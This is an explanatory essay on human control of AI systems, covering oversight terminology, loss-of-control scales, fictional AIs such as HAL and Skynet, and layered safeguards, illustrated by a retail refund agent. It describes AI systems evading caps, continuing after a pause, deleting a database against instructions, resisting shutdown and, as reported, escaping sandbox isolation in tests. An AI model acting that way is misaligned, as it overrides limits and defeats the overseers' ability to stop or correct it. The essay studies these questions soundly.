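# Whether AI systems will remain under human control

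## What does it mean for people to control an AI system?

Human control of artificial intelligence is people's practical ability to set what an AI system does and to stop or correct it in time. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) trace the problem of control back to steam engines, which workers ran by hand with valves and switches. In their account, factory robots later followed programs that engineers had written in advance, and machine-learning systems now base their decisions on data in ways that are often hard for anyone to follow.

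The newest development is the AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A commercial agent has a developer, the organisation that built it, and a deployer, the organisation that puts it to use. Some researchers see the involvement of these organisations as a reason to expect that people will stay in charge, while others expect human oversight to erode. The two groups can easily misunderstand each other because "control" can mean three different things. Authority is the right to decide. Effective control is the ability to step in before the consequences occur. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences.

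### A refund agent under three arrangements

An online retailer might use an AI agent to read complaints, check them against order records and pay about 2,000 refunds in an eight-hour working day.

At first a clerk approves every refund the AI system proposes. She has the authority to refuse, and she also has control because no money moves until she clicks. Her manager can ask her to explain a bad decision, and the retailer answers to its customers and owners. But she gets 2,000 requests in eight hours, which leaves about 14 seconds for each, hardly enough to open the order record. She still has the authority to refuse but now has little control, and even less if she shares the common tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs (automation bias).

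Next, the retailer lets the agent pay refunds on its own and gives the clerk a dashboard with running totals and a pause button. She now has authority over whether the agent runs but not over individual refunds, and her control covers only payments that have not yet gone out. The retailer is still accountable for every refund, and her manager may still ask why she allowed a series of bad ones, including those paid before the totals looked odd.

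In the last arrangement, nobody watches the agent as it issues refunds. An auditor reviews a sample of them once a month and writes a report, which can recommend changes, but he cannot stop a payment. The head of customer service has the authority to tighten the rules or withdraw the agent, but the audit only helps her with the next month's refunds. The retailer is accountable for all the refunds the agent issues between audits.

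A person or company can also have only one of the three. An engineer with access to the payment database can halt the agent in seconds but has no right to decide who gets a refund. A developer may be able to change the agent's behaviour overnight with an update, while its contract makes the deployer responsible for the results. And the clerk with 14 seconds per case may be blamed for errors she had no real chance to catch. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), lists the belief that human operators have the authority to decide as one of the "wrong assumptions" about how people and automated systems work together.

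Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides accountability into answerability, which falls on the person in a position to explain a decision, and accountability in a narrower sense, which makes someone a fair target for blame. In the paper's example, an executive named Herbert interviews job applicants, ranks them and signs off on the choice. If a rejected applicant complains of discrimination, a panel can ask Herbert for his reasons and blame him if they are bad. If his decision instead relies on an opaque hiring system with a hidden bias, Herbert still signs off on the choice but can explain much less of it.

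### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms for these arrangements describe a person's position relative to a loop, the repeating cycle of decision and action. A human in the loop must approve each decision or action before it takes effect, like the clerk at the start. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in, like the clerk at her dashboard. People are out of the loop when the system acts without human input, as with each refund under the monthly audit.

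Military debate made the terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" familiar. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to classify robotic weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a human command, one with a human on the loop fires under an operator who can override it, and one with a human out of the loop fires with no human involvement. The report also counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop.

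The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use the words somewhat differently and name three ways to arrange oversight: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. As *Human Agency and Oversight* quotes them, a human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, which "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation, which is a weaker power than the override Human Rights Watch had in mind. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it, including whether to use it at all. At the retailer, the head of customer service is in command under all three arrangements.

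*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes matching the form of human oversight to the risk, with a person in the loop for medium and high risks and on the loop for low ones. In its clinical trial examples, a researcher in the loop confirms each participant an AI system has selected. With a person on the loop, the system processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and flags the ones it cannot handle. The paper's example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the system's safety predictions. This looks very much like being in the loop, so the labels are a rough guide at best. The side-effect example also depends on the system flagging the right cases, since the person hears only about those.

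### Before, during and after

What people can still change about an AI system's behavior depends on when they act. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes timing central to its distinction between control and oversight. Control consists of operational measures that people take before or during use to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, repair them, or give someone a reason to avoid the next one. The distinction draws partly on research on company boards, where control is the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do. In everyday use, oversight is a broader word for watching and assessing a system, with or without the power to intervene. Whichever definition is used, oversight can prevent harm only if it triggers some form of control.

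Control before deployment consists of limits: which accounts the agent can reach, how much it can pay, which requests it must pass to a person. For some machines no other kind is possible. A car's fuel injection works too fast for any driver to supervise, so engineers fix its limits in advance. Control during use depends on a race against the clock. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article from October 2026 on military systems, sets out the whole sequence, which comes to a simple inequality:

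time to detect + time to decide + time to intervene + time to confirm < time until the harm is done

If the dashboard clerk needs 20 minutes from the first bad refund to be sure that her pause has worked, as many as 83 payments could go out in that time, at one refund every 14.4 seconds. If the retailer had capped refunds at $200 before launch, it could lose at most $16,600. If it had also held every payment for an hour, she could stop all of them. Her control over those payments therefore depends entirely on whether someone set up the hold before she started work.

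Control after the fact depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Manheim and Homewood point to banks, which catch some frauds late and still reverse the transaction. They also suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure of such arrangements. If the retailer's auditor samples 10% of refunds, spots 80% of the wrong ones in his sample, and the retailer recovers half of that money, the audit repairs 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 4%, of the damage. The audit does almost nothing to stop bad refunds, but it may still be worth having because what the auditor finds can lead to a lower cap.

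### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" still has no agreed definition, as Liu and Xu note. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and diplomats soon took it up in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account. It starts from the observation that a human's presence is not enough for control, because someone in the loop can do no more than push a button when a light goes on, without the information or options to do anything else.

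One account of human control over AI draws on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The account derives two conditions from this theory, both necessary for a machine to be under human control.

The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on them. Its behaviour must therefore change when those reasons or facts change. For example, the agent would pay if the parcel had arrived broken but not if it had arrived intact. Good results alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but turned out to be relying on the snow in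 the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineers usually ask how directly an operator's actions drive a machine, whereas tracking concerns how far the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons, regardless of who is operating it.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position both to understand what it can do and to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails in this case because no one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility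 for it.

A system can easily meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the refund agent applies the retailer's policy faithfully and would change its decisions if the facts or the policy changed. It satisfies tracking. But the engineers who know where it breaks down think refunds are customer service's responsibility, and the head of customer service, who accepts that responsibility, has had no training and believes the agent cannot be fooled. Tracing therefore fails, and nobody will notice until the agent mishandles a case. Now suppose the head of customer service has the training and the test results, and knows that refunds are her responsibility, but the agent has learned to approve complaints that come with a photograph, whatever the photograph shows. Tracing is satisfied, but tracking fails because the agent's decisions do not follow her reasons.

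Declaring someone responsible after the fact does not satisfy the tracing condition. Kozlovski takes the case of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom a self-driving Uber test car killed in 2018. For tracing to hold, the safety driver would have needed training for the role and a car designed so that she could feasibly act in time. Kozlovski also finds a gap in the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, because those reasons do not always favour one answer. Suppose an agent must decide whether to refund a loyal customer whose claim is two days late. If kindness favours the refund, consistency favours refusing it, and neither clearly outweighs the other, a designer cannot work out from the tracking condition what to build.

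Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good conduct. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions for such control, and she is culpable because she meets them.

### Degrees of losing control

Loss of control means that the people responsible for a system can no longer prevent, stop or contain its consequential actions in time. People often use the phrase for much less serious events. Eurasia Review distinguishes four kinds of event, which the refund agent can illustrate in order of seriousness.

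| Degree | With the refund agent | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | It recommends a refund for a parcel that arrived intact | Refuse, if someone checks |
| Unauthorised action | It splits a $600 refund into three payments to get round its $200 cap | Pause it, recover the money, close the gap |
| Failed attempt to stop it | The clerk presses pause and the screen confirms, but a second process that the agent started goes on paying | Block the payment account, if they find out soon enough |
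| A system nobody can recover | Payments continue and every route for stopping them has failed | Nothing that works |

Loss of control in the strict sense begins in the third row. A forgotten background process is enough, even if the system never rebels. The last row is far-fetched for a refund agent, because a bank can close the account. It becomes a serious possibility only for a system with resources and access that its deployer can't take away.

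Official definitions fall at different points on this scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two that came out of long consultations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts wrote for some thirty countries and international bodies, reserves the term "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". A coding system recently wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions, which arguably counts as loss of control under the first definition but plainly does not under the second.

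Stix and colleagues rank losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily and that falls below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the main example. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the damage in dollars, and four of those ended in extinction. They acknowledge that their chart uses the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. It therefore cannot show a costly accident that someone ends with one switch, or a minor nuisance that nobody can turn off, though these are the most important cases to distinguish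 when the question is control.

People can also lose control of an AI system without it evading them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts a distinction between active loss, in which a system evades or opposes human oversight, and passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions because their competitors do or because they trust the results. The retailer might passively lose control if it kept the monthly audit for years and no longer employed anyone who could process a refund by hand. It could still switch the agent off, but nobody would be willing to, because the retailer would then have no way to process refunds.

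### Three versions of one claim

"Humans control AI" can be a description, a prediction or a norm, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Read as a description, the claim that AI systems are under human control means that people control the systems in use now. An organisation chart or a written policy shows little more than who has authority. Better evidence would be how often reviewers catch errors, how long an organisation takes to revoke an agent's access everywhere, and whether records that the agent cannot alter confirm that it stopped. Where such records are missing, Eurasia Review treats control as unverified, rather than as present or lost. That seems right, and control is probably unverified for many systems in ordinary use.

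The prediction is that people will keep controlling AI as systems become more capable and organisations delegate more to them. Today's good record is weak evidence for this if the conditions that produced it are changing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, interviewed 25 experts for a report in May 2026 and concluded, as quoted in Eurasia Review, that current oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode, absent effective intervention". That conclusion is based on informed judgment rather than direct measurement. Trends would be stronger evidence, such as whether reviewers keep up as outputs grow longer and harder to check, whether firms that keep people in the loop lose business to firms that do not, and whether organisations withdraw permissions after something goes wrong.

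Governments have largely accepted the norm that people should control AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output and decide not to use the system. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed a US-led declaration on military AI that commits them to safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. These texts show what governments think should happen, but they are poor evidence that it happens in practice.

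Evidence about whether human oversight works still affects whether it should be required. EDPS calls oversight effective only when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so a finding that reviewers make decisions worse would count against requiring them. It would not if the requirement rests on something else, such as the view that a person should answer for decisions about other people. If nobody can usefully supervise a system, a duty to control it becomes a reason not to deploy it. Manheim and Homewood cite a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that argues developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

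## How does AI in fiction differ from AI in use?

Films about dangerous AI seldom show anyone buying the system, testing it or signing for it, but four of the best known make clear who put the machine in charge. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft travelling to Jupiter. The computers in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984) all control American nuclear weapons.

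| Film | Who gave the computer its authority | What they told it to do | Who could stop it | What happened when they tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001* | American space officials | Run the ship and report accurately, but hide the mission's purpose from the crew | The two astronauts awake on board | It killed four of the five crew, and the survivor switched it off |
| *Colossus* | The US President | Control the nuclear arsenal and prevent war | Nobody, by design | It exploded nuclear missiles and took over the world |
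| *WarGames* | Military officials, on an engineer's advice | Simulate nuclear war, learn from it and carry out launches | Its operators, by logging in | It locked them out, then gave up once it learned that nobody could win |
| *The Terminator* | The US military | Run the country's defence network | Its operators, for a short time | It started a nuclear war |

### Four machines and their managers

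David Bowman and Frank Poole, the astronauts on duty, rely on HAL for accurate information, but officials on Earth have ordered it to conceal the purpose of the voyage. The film leaves HAL's motives open, but *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) points to an early screenplay in which Mission Control blames an "incompatible conflict" between HAL's truthfulness and its instructions to lie. In the novel, HAL reasons that if the crew were dead, it would not have to lie to them.

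The mission has safeguards. Mission Control runs a computer of the same model, which finds that HAL has wrongly reported a fault in the ship's antenna. Bowman and Poole discuss disconnecting HAL, but HAL reads their lips. HAL kills Poole and three hibernating colleagues and locks Bowman out. Bowman gets back in through a manual emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules one at a time until it stops. People narrowly keep control of the ship because its builders included a door and an off switch that HAL cannot operate. Yet nobody seems to have known both what the secret order said and how it would affect HAL. In Arthur C. Clarke's sequel, HAL's designer discovers the contradiction years later.

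No one can get inside Colossus to switch it off. Its builders seal it in the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat, presumably because an enemy could use any off switch that its owners could. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart and asks for a link to it. When the leaders of both countries cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other side. The leaders restore the link and Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys an oil field and a nearby town. Programmers then try to overload Colossus, which has them executed. The two governments also start secretly fitting their missiles with fake triggers, but Colossus notices and detonates two missiles, killing thousands. In the novel on which the film is based, the President is eager to give up the burden of the arsenal, while the computer's designer has doubts.

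In *WarGames*, officials deliberately take people out of the launch decision. During a surprise drill, many missile officers refuse to turn their keys. McKittrick, an engineer, concludes that the officers are the weak point, and IT Brew quotes his advice: "Get the men out of the loop." General Beringer wants to keep "our boys" in the decision, as We Are the Mutants' *Falken's Maze* (2016) recounts, but McKittrick gets his way. A teenager who thinks he has found a games company then starts a simulated war on the military's computer, and the screens at headquarters fill with Soviet missiles.

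The officers nearly retaliate. They wait only because the computer's designer and two teenagers persuade them to, and the bases shown under attack report that they are unharmed. But the computer starts searching for the launch codes itself. No missile officers are left to refuse, the operators cannot log in, and disconnecting the machine would launch all the missiles. It stops after playing enough tic-tac-toe and simulating enough wars to learn that some games have no winner. McKittrick had treated the missile officers' reluctance to launch as a defect, though it was the only safeguard that did not depend on the computer. The film's director, John Badham, thought the danger lay in delegating authority until "we don't know who's the servant and who's the master," as he said in an interview quoted in TCM's *war games*.

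*The Terminator* gives the least detailed account. A soldier from the future explains in a few lines that the military trusted a computer network, Skynet, to run its defences, and that Skynet decided to exterminate humanity. The 1991 sequel adds a funding bill in Congress, a date on which Skynet goes online and a panicked attempt to shut it down 25 days later. Skynet responds by attacking Russia, knowing that the counterattack will kill its operators. By the third film, a named Air Force general is in charge of the project.

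### From purchase to shutdown

Unlike an AI in fiction, the refund agent would be managed through routine business procedures. The retailer's purchasing department would compare suppliers and negotiate a contract that settles who fixes faults and who pays for them. The head of customer service would sign as the agent's owner. IT staff would give it one payment account with a $200 cap and no access to payroll or the stock system, and would send its logs to storage that the agent cannot edit. An incident plan would list who pauses the agent, who investigates and who writes to the customers. When the retailer replaced the agent, someone would have to cancel its passwords, which is easy to forget because the agent has already stopped working.

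The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a general version of this routine in January 2023 as its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Its core consists of 72 outcomes grouped under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

"Govern" concerns the organisation itself. NIST asks it to keep an inventory of its AI systems, write down who is responsible for what, train those people and plan for failures in products it buys. Senior executives should take responsibility for decisions about risk. The organisation should also define who oversees each system and plan how to retire it safely.

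"Map" means describing a system before anyone relies on it: its purpose, its setting, the limits of its knowledge, the people it could affect, and how likely and how large the harms might be. The description should give managers enough information to decide whether to go ahead. The retailer might learn at this stage that 3% of its complaints concern medical devices, and that a wrong refund decision matters much more for those.

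To "measure" is to test the system in realistic conditions, keep monitoring it in operation and bring in assessors who did not build it. The retailer could give the agent 1,000 old complaints, including 50 known frauds, and count how many of the frauds it pays. NIST also wants users to be able to report problems and appeal outcomes.

Under "manage", people act on what they have found. They decide whether the system should go into use, rank its risks, choose whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one, and record any risk that remains. They need a procedure for risks that nobody foresaw. Someone must have the duty and the means to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. If the risks are unacceptable, NIST advises organisations to stop development or deployment until they can manage them.

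An assessor using this list would have delayed all four fictional projects. Mapping HAL's task would have meant comparing its two conflicting orders. Colossus would have failed because its operators have no way to deactivate it, and the computer in *WarGames* would have failed because switching it off launches the missiles. Skynet's operators learn how it responds to a shutdown only after it controls the weapons.

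In The Business Standard's *How a professional risk manager views threats posed by AI*, risk manager and Bloomberg columnist Aaron Brown called the framework and the other official AI documents of 2023 "lacking" and found more appreciation for risk principles in fiction. He objects that officials imagine bad paths and promise not to take them, although there are far too many paths to list. He prefers a reverse stress test, in which people assume that the disaster has happened and ask what they wish someone had done. He thinks Clarke reasoned this way when he gave the astronauts manual overrides that HAL did not control.

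Brown is too hard on NIST, since the framework calls for an off switch and a plan for unforeseen risks. But it contains little about a system that works against its own off switch, and anyone doing his exercise would reach that problem in the first five minutes. The two methods complement each other, and a retailer could do both in an afternoon.

### The argument from the contrast

The difference between HAL and a refund agent suggests a simple argument for not worrying:

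1. In fiction, AI systems do harm because nobody manages them.
2. People manage the AI systems in use.
3. Fears drawn from fiction therefore do not apply to the AI systems in use.

In an article for general readers, written for IBM before the 2025 Academy Awards, Gomstyn and Jonker argue that engineers could have prevented most film disasters with "fairly run-of-the-mill tools": virtual boundaries for robots, remote kill switches, limits on what code a system may run, and a second AI system that checks the first. IBM sells software for governing AI, and the article ends by advertising it, which is a reason to check the claim against the films.

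One article's proposals for stopping fictional AIs do poorly when checked against the films' plots. According to the article, a second computer would have stopped HAL, but Mission Control already has one, and its correct answer does not stop HAL. Ben Gelman of the security firm Sophos says in the article that Skynet could have done nothing without outgoing connections, but the military wanted Skynet to run its weapons, which required connecting it to them. The safeguards missing from these films are mostly ones that the owners had a reason to leave out. Ordinary products involve the same tradeoff on a smaller scale. A refund agent with no access to payments is safe, but it cannot pay a refund.

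The first premise is therefore false of all four stories. Someone is almost always put in charge, whether a president, a general, an engineer or a mission controller. Some of these people give bad orders, and others give away their ability to intervene.

AI systems in use have owners who answer for them, but the owners may not be able to stop a system in time, and a system can cause harm without rebelling. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that the danger is a machine that obeys too literally. Companies owned and managed the systems it gives as examples, which were trading algorithms that set off a sudden market crash and a YouTube recommender that promoted misinformation because it kept people watching.

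People can oversee systems that act faster than they can by setting limits beforehand, although such limits catch only the problems that somebody anticipated. In the stock market crash of May 2010, an exchange's preset, automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to halt the fall. The Brookings commentary says that existing rules assume people at the critical points, but its claim that AI agents act too fast for human oversight is too strong.

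The argument is partly right. Screenwriters need a disaster, so the number of films in which AI runs amok is no evidence of how often it would do so in practice. Someone who fears an AI takeover only because of *The Terminator* doesn't yet have a good reason to fear one.

A fear that starts in a film can still be correct. The writers of *WarGames* asked Willis Ware, a computer-security expert at the RAND Corporation, whether an outsider could reach a military computer by telephone. Ware told them that even a secure machine might allow remote access so that people could work at weekends. Gomstyn and Jonker report that the film led President Ronald Reagan to start the work behind a national directive on protecting government networks.

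Some fears about AI also have support that doesn't come from films. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Rojas cites, argues that a highly capable machine can cause a catastrophe without evil intentions if people cannot state completely and correctly what they want. Russell may be mistaken, but the fact that HAL is fictional does not refute his argument. The paperclip thought experiment illustrates a similar point with a machine that has a harmless-sounding goal.

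The argument is also weak because it relies on arrangements that people can change. McKittrick changes his after one disappointing drill. The retailer might raise its agent's cap from $200 to $2,000 for the Christmas rush, then drop the one-hour hold because customers complain about slow refunds, then stop reading the logs because nothing has gone wrong. Each decision would be easy to defend. A prediction that people will stay in control therefore needs evidence that the safeguards will last, which a description of today's safeguards cannot provide.

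A fear drawn from fiction needs evidence from outside the fiction. Anyone who holds it should be able to name the safeguard that would fail and explain why its owners would not notice or care.

### What stories do to public expectations

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

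| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI lets people live much longer | Inhumanity: they stop being human on the way |
| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: machines meet people's desires | Alienation: people lose interest in one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over enemies | Uprising: AI turns that power on its owners |

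In their account, the hopes in one column tend to become the fears in the other when people lose control of the technology. *Colossus* shows both the hope and the fear in the last row.

Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK about these eight ideas and published the results as *Scary Robots* (2019). Of the respondents, 42% gave a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. Only the ideas that AI could make life easier and that it could extend life caused more excitement than concern. The survey shows which stories people recognise and how they react to them, but it can't establish that films caused the reactions, because people may also have picked up the ideas from the news or at work.

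In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people who already dislike such weapons may remember those films better or choose to watch them.

In the article by Gomstyn and Jonker, Phaedra Boinodiris of IBM worries that audiences will come to think only Skynet and HAL could do harm and will overlook biased systems already in use. The British survey partly supports her at best. Respondents were more familiar with ideas about automation than with the idea of AI becoming more powerful than people. They also felt they had no influence over how AI develops, and many attributed this to the power of companies and governments. Telling these people that AI has owners is unlikely to reassure them, because they are worried about those owners.

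### Has fiction come closer to fact?

Several writers in 2026 thought that AI in fiction had come to resemble AI in use. In *Cineplexity*, a film discussion on the American broadcaster NPR, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) described cinema's long history of killer AI as stories that now "feel more real than ever". That fairly describes a mood, though a week's headlines can make a film feel more real. An IT Brew article describes the runaway computer in *WarGames* as familiar now that technology companies are building agents. Garrett Gross, a security executive interviewed for the article, blames autonomous disasters, on screen and off, on people who did not think through the worst case.

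Rojas accepts HAL as a guide but rejects Skynet, because the story of a conscious machine that hates people distracts from the harder questions. He gives the example of a passenger who asks to reach the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver knows without being told that this does not include stealing a car or cutting through a playground, but nobody could list every such exception for a machine. Rojas thinks HAL's basic problem now occurs in real systems, and he cites OpenAI models that got round their isolation from the internet during security tests in July 2026.

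Rojas's comparison with HAL is looser than he makes it sound. HAL has two orders and cannot obey both. According to OpenAI, as Rojas reports it, some of the agents faced tasks they apparently could not solve and kept trying riskier methods, which is closer to the behavior of his airport passenger. The agents' behavior does count against one of the ordinary safeguards Gomstyn and Jonker describe, since they present isolation from outside systems as a dependable way to contain an AI.

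Others reject the idea that AI has brought a new kind of danger. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, traces the worry back to older stories and asks of each artificial being what its makers authorised it to do, how they could stop it and how it failed. Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, guards Crete by throwing boulders at approaching ships and cannot tell a pirate from a trader or a refugee. He dies when the sorceress Medea removes the nail that seals his only vein. The golem of Prague is a clay figure that protects the city's Jews, and Rabbi Loew deactivates it every Friday evening before the Sabbath. Radanliev concludes that harm from artificial agents comes from human design and poor governance rather than from the machine's autonomy, and that responsibility always stays with people.

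He chose his cases because each isolates one feature of delegated power, and he left out Frankenstein's creature and the robots of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* His finding that such stories consistently include a way to override the machine may therefore partly reflect this selection, and *Colossus* would not easily fit it. He also presents his claim about responsibility as a view of where it ought to lie, which leaves open whether anyone can still intervene. The President in *Colossus*, for example, remains responsible for handing over the missiles long after he has lost the power to stop them.

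## Why do some researchers expect people to stay in control?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made one of the most detailed cases that people will stay in charge of AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They argue that AI is a tool, that its effects depend on how people build it into products and adopt it, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

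Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the view in "AI as Normal Technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription. The prediction covers a world where AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, but they don't try to predict what comes after that. They describe what they think is the median outcome, without giving probabilities.

### From capability to power

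Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to go on increasing indefinitely, but they think society can limit how much power a capable system gets. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In their view, growing capability may give AI systems more power, which may then lead to a loss of control, but capability does not turn into power by itself. Worries about losing control usually start from intelligence instead, on the reasoning that people will not be able to restrain machines far more intelligent than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the question. Researchers who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to assume that capable systems will get power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make a system's aims match what people want.

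If the retailer replaced the refund agent's model with one ten times better at reading complaints, the agent would still have a $200 cap and no access to payroll unless someone at the retailer changed those limits. But a more capable model is more likely to find a way around the cap, such as splitting a $600 refund into three payments. People therefore have to keep improving the limits as the systems improve.

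Whether they can do so depends on whether people who use AI remain a match for AI acting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that biology does not set the limits of human ability. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as one more tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. The main exception they allow is speed, as in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the computer. They think few real tasks resemble chess. For those that do require superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole.

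But a person with an AI tool isn't automatically a match for the AI. The clerk with 14 seconds per refund works with AI but adds almost nothing to it. The premise holds only if people have time and their own sources of information, and an employer can save money by cutting both.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations won't let a system make consequential decisions until it has worked reliably in less critical ones. The retailer might let the agent handle $20 refunds for three months before raising the cap to $200. As evidence that organisations are cautious, they cite their earlier study of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour and make decisions about them, such as estimates of criminal risk. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

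One reason these researchers give is that complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. The software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This failure is a good reason for hospitals to be careful, but it is a poor argument for gradual trust, because the tool had passed its early tests.

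Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep control mainly because control is profitable. They write that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". This argument is most convincing where a company loses money from its own errors. The retailer loses money when the refund agent pays claims it should refuse, so it will want to fix the problem. It has less reason to look for claims the agent wrongly refuses, because those errors save it money and its customers bear the loss.

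These researchers expect regulation to fill gaps in AI safety, as it did in American meatpacking, mining and aviation, where companies had left others to suffer the consequences of poor safety. They also find self-driving cars encouraging, but they cite social media as a counterexample. Social harms are usually harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than car crashes are to a faulty product, and regulators have been slow to act.

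By May 2026 they sounded less confident about government. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they complained that decades of accumulating veto points had made it hard for the American government to act. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as auditing. If they are right, the gaps could stay open for years.

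### Between approving every action and trusting the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control dwell too much on two extremes, one that relies on training to give the model the right aims and one in which a person approves every action. They doubt that either would work well. They argue that approving every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so in most settings either the reviewer starts approving actions without really checking them or the firm loses out to a rival with a less safe system. Studies of human reviewers can test whether reviewers stop checking. Doubting this kind of approval is a large concession from people who expect human control to last, because many people take "human oversight" to mean a person approving each decision.

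They look instead to a middle range of controls, most of which engineers already use on other machines and software.

| Control | How it works | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Someone assesses the system before launch and at intervals afterwards | A tester runs old complaints through the agent, and an auditor samples its refunds |
| Monitoring | People watch for unexpected behaviour and step in | The clerk watches the running totals |
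| Fail-safe | The system falls back to a safe state when it malfunctions | If the agent can't open the order record, it pays nothing |
| Circuit breaker | The system stops automatically when a measure crosses a preset limit | Payments stop at 300 refunds in an hour |
| Least privilege | The system gets only the access its task requires | The agent can use one payment account and cannot reach payroll |
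| Reversible actions | Designers make sure that people can undo what the system does | Every payment waits an hour before it goes out |
| Escalation | The system passes uncertain or risky cases to a person | The agent sends the hardest 5% of claims to the clerk |

If the agent escalated only the hardest 5% of claims, the clerk would review 100 a day instead of 2,000 and have nearly five minutes for each instead of 14 seconds. She would still have to rely on the agent to pick the right 100.

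The circuit breaker can also miss some faults. The agent normally pays about 250 refunds an hour. If a fault made it pay an extra 40 wrongful refunds an hour, it would stay below the limit and pay 320 of them in an eight-hour day. An auditor who sampled a tenth of that day's refunds would find about 32 wrongful ones and almost certainly notice the pattern, though perhaps not until the end of the month. The controls are much stronger together than any of them is alone.

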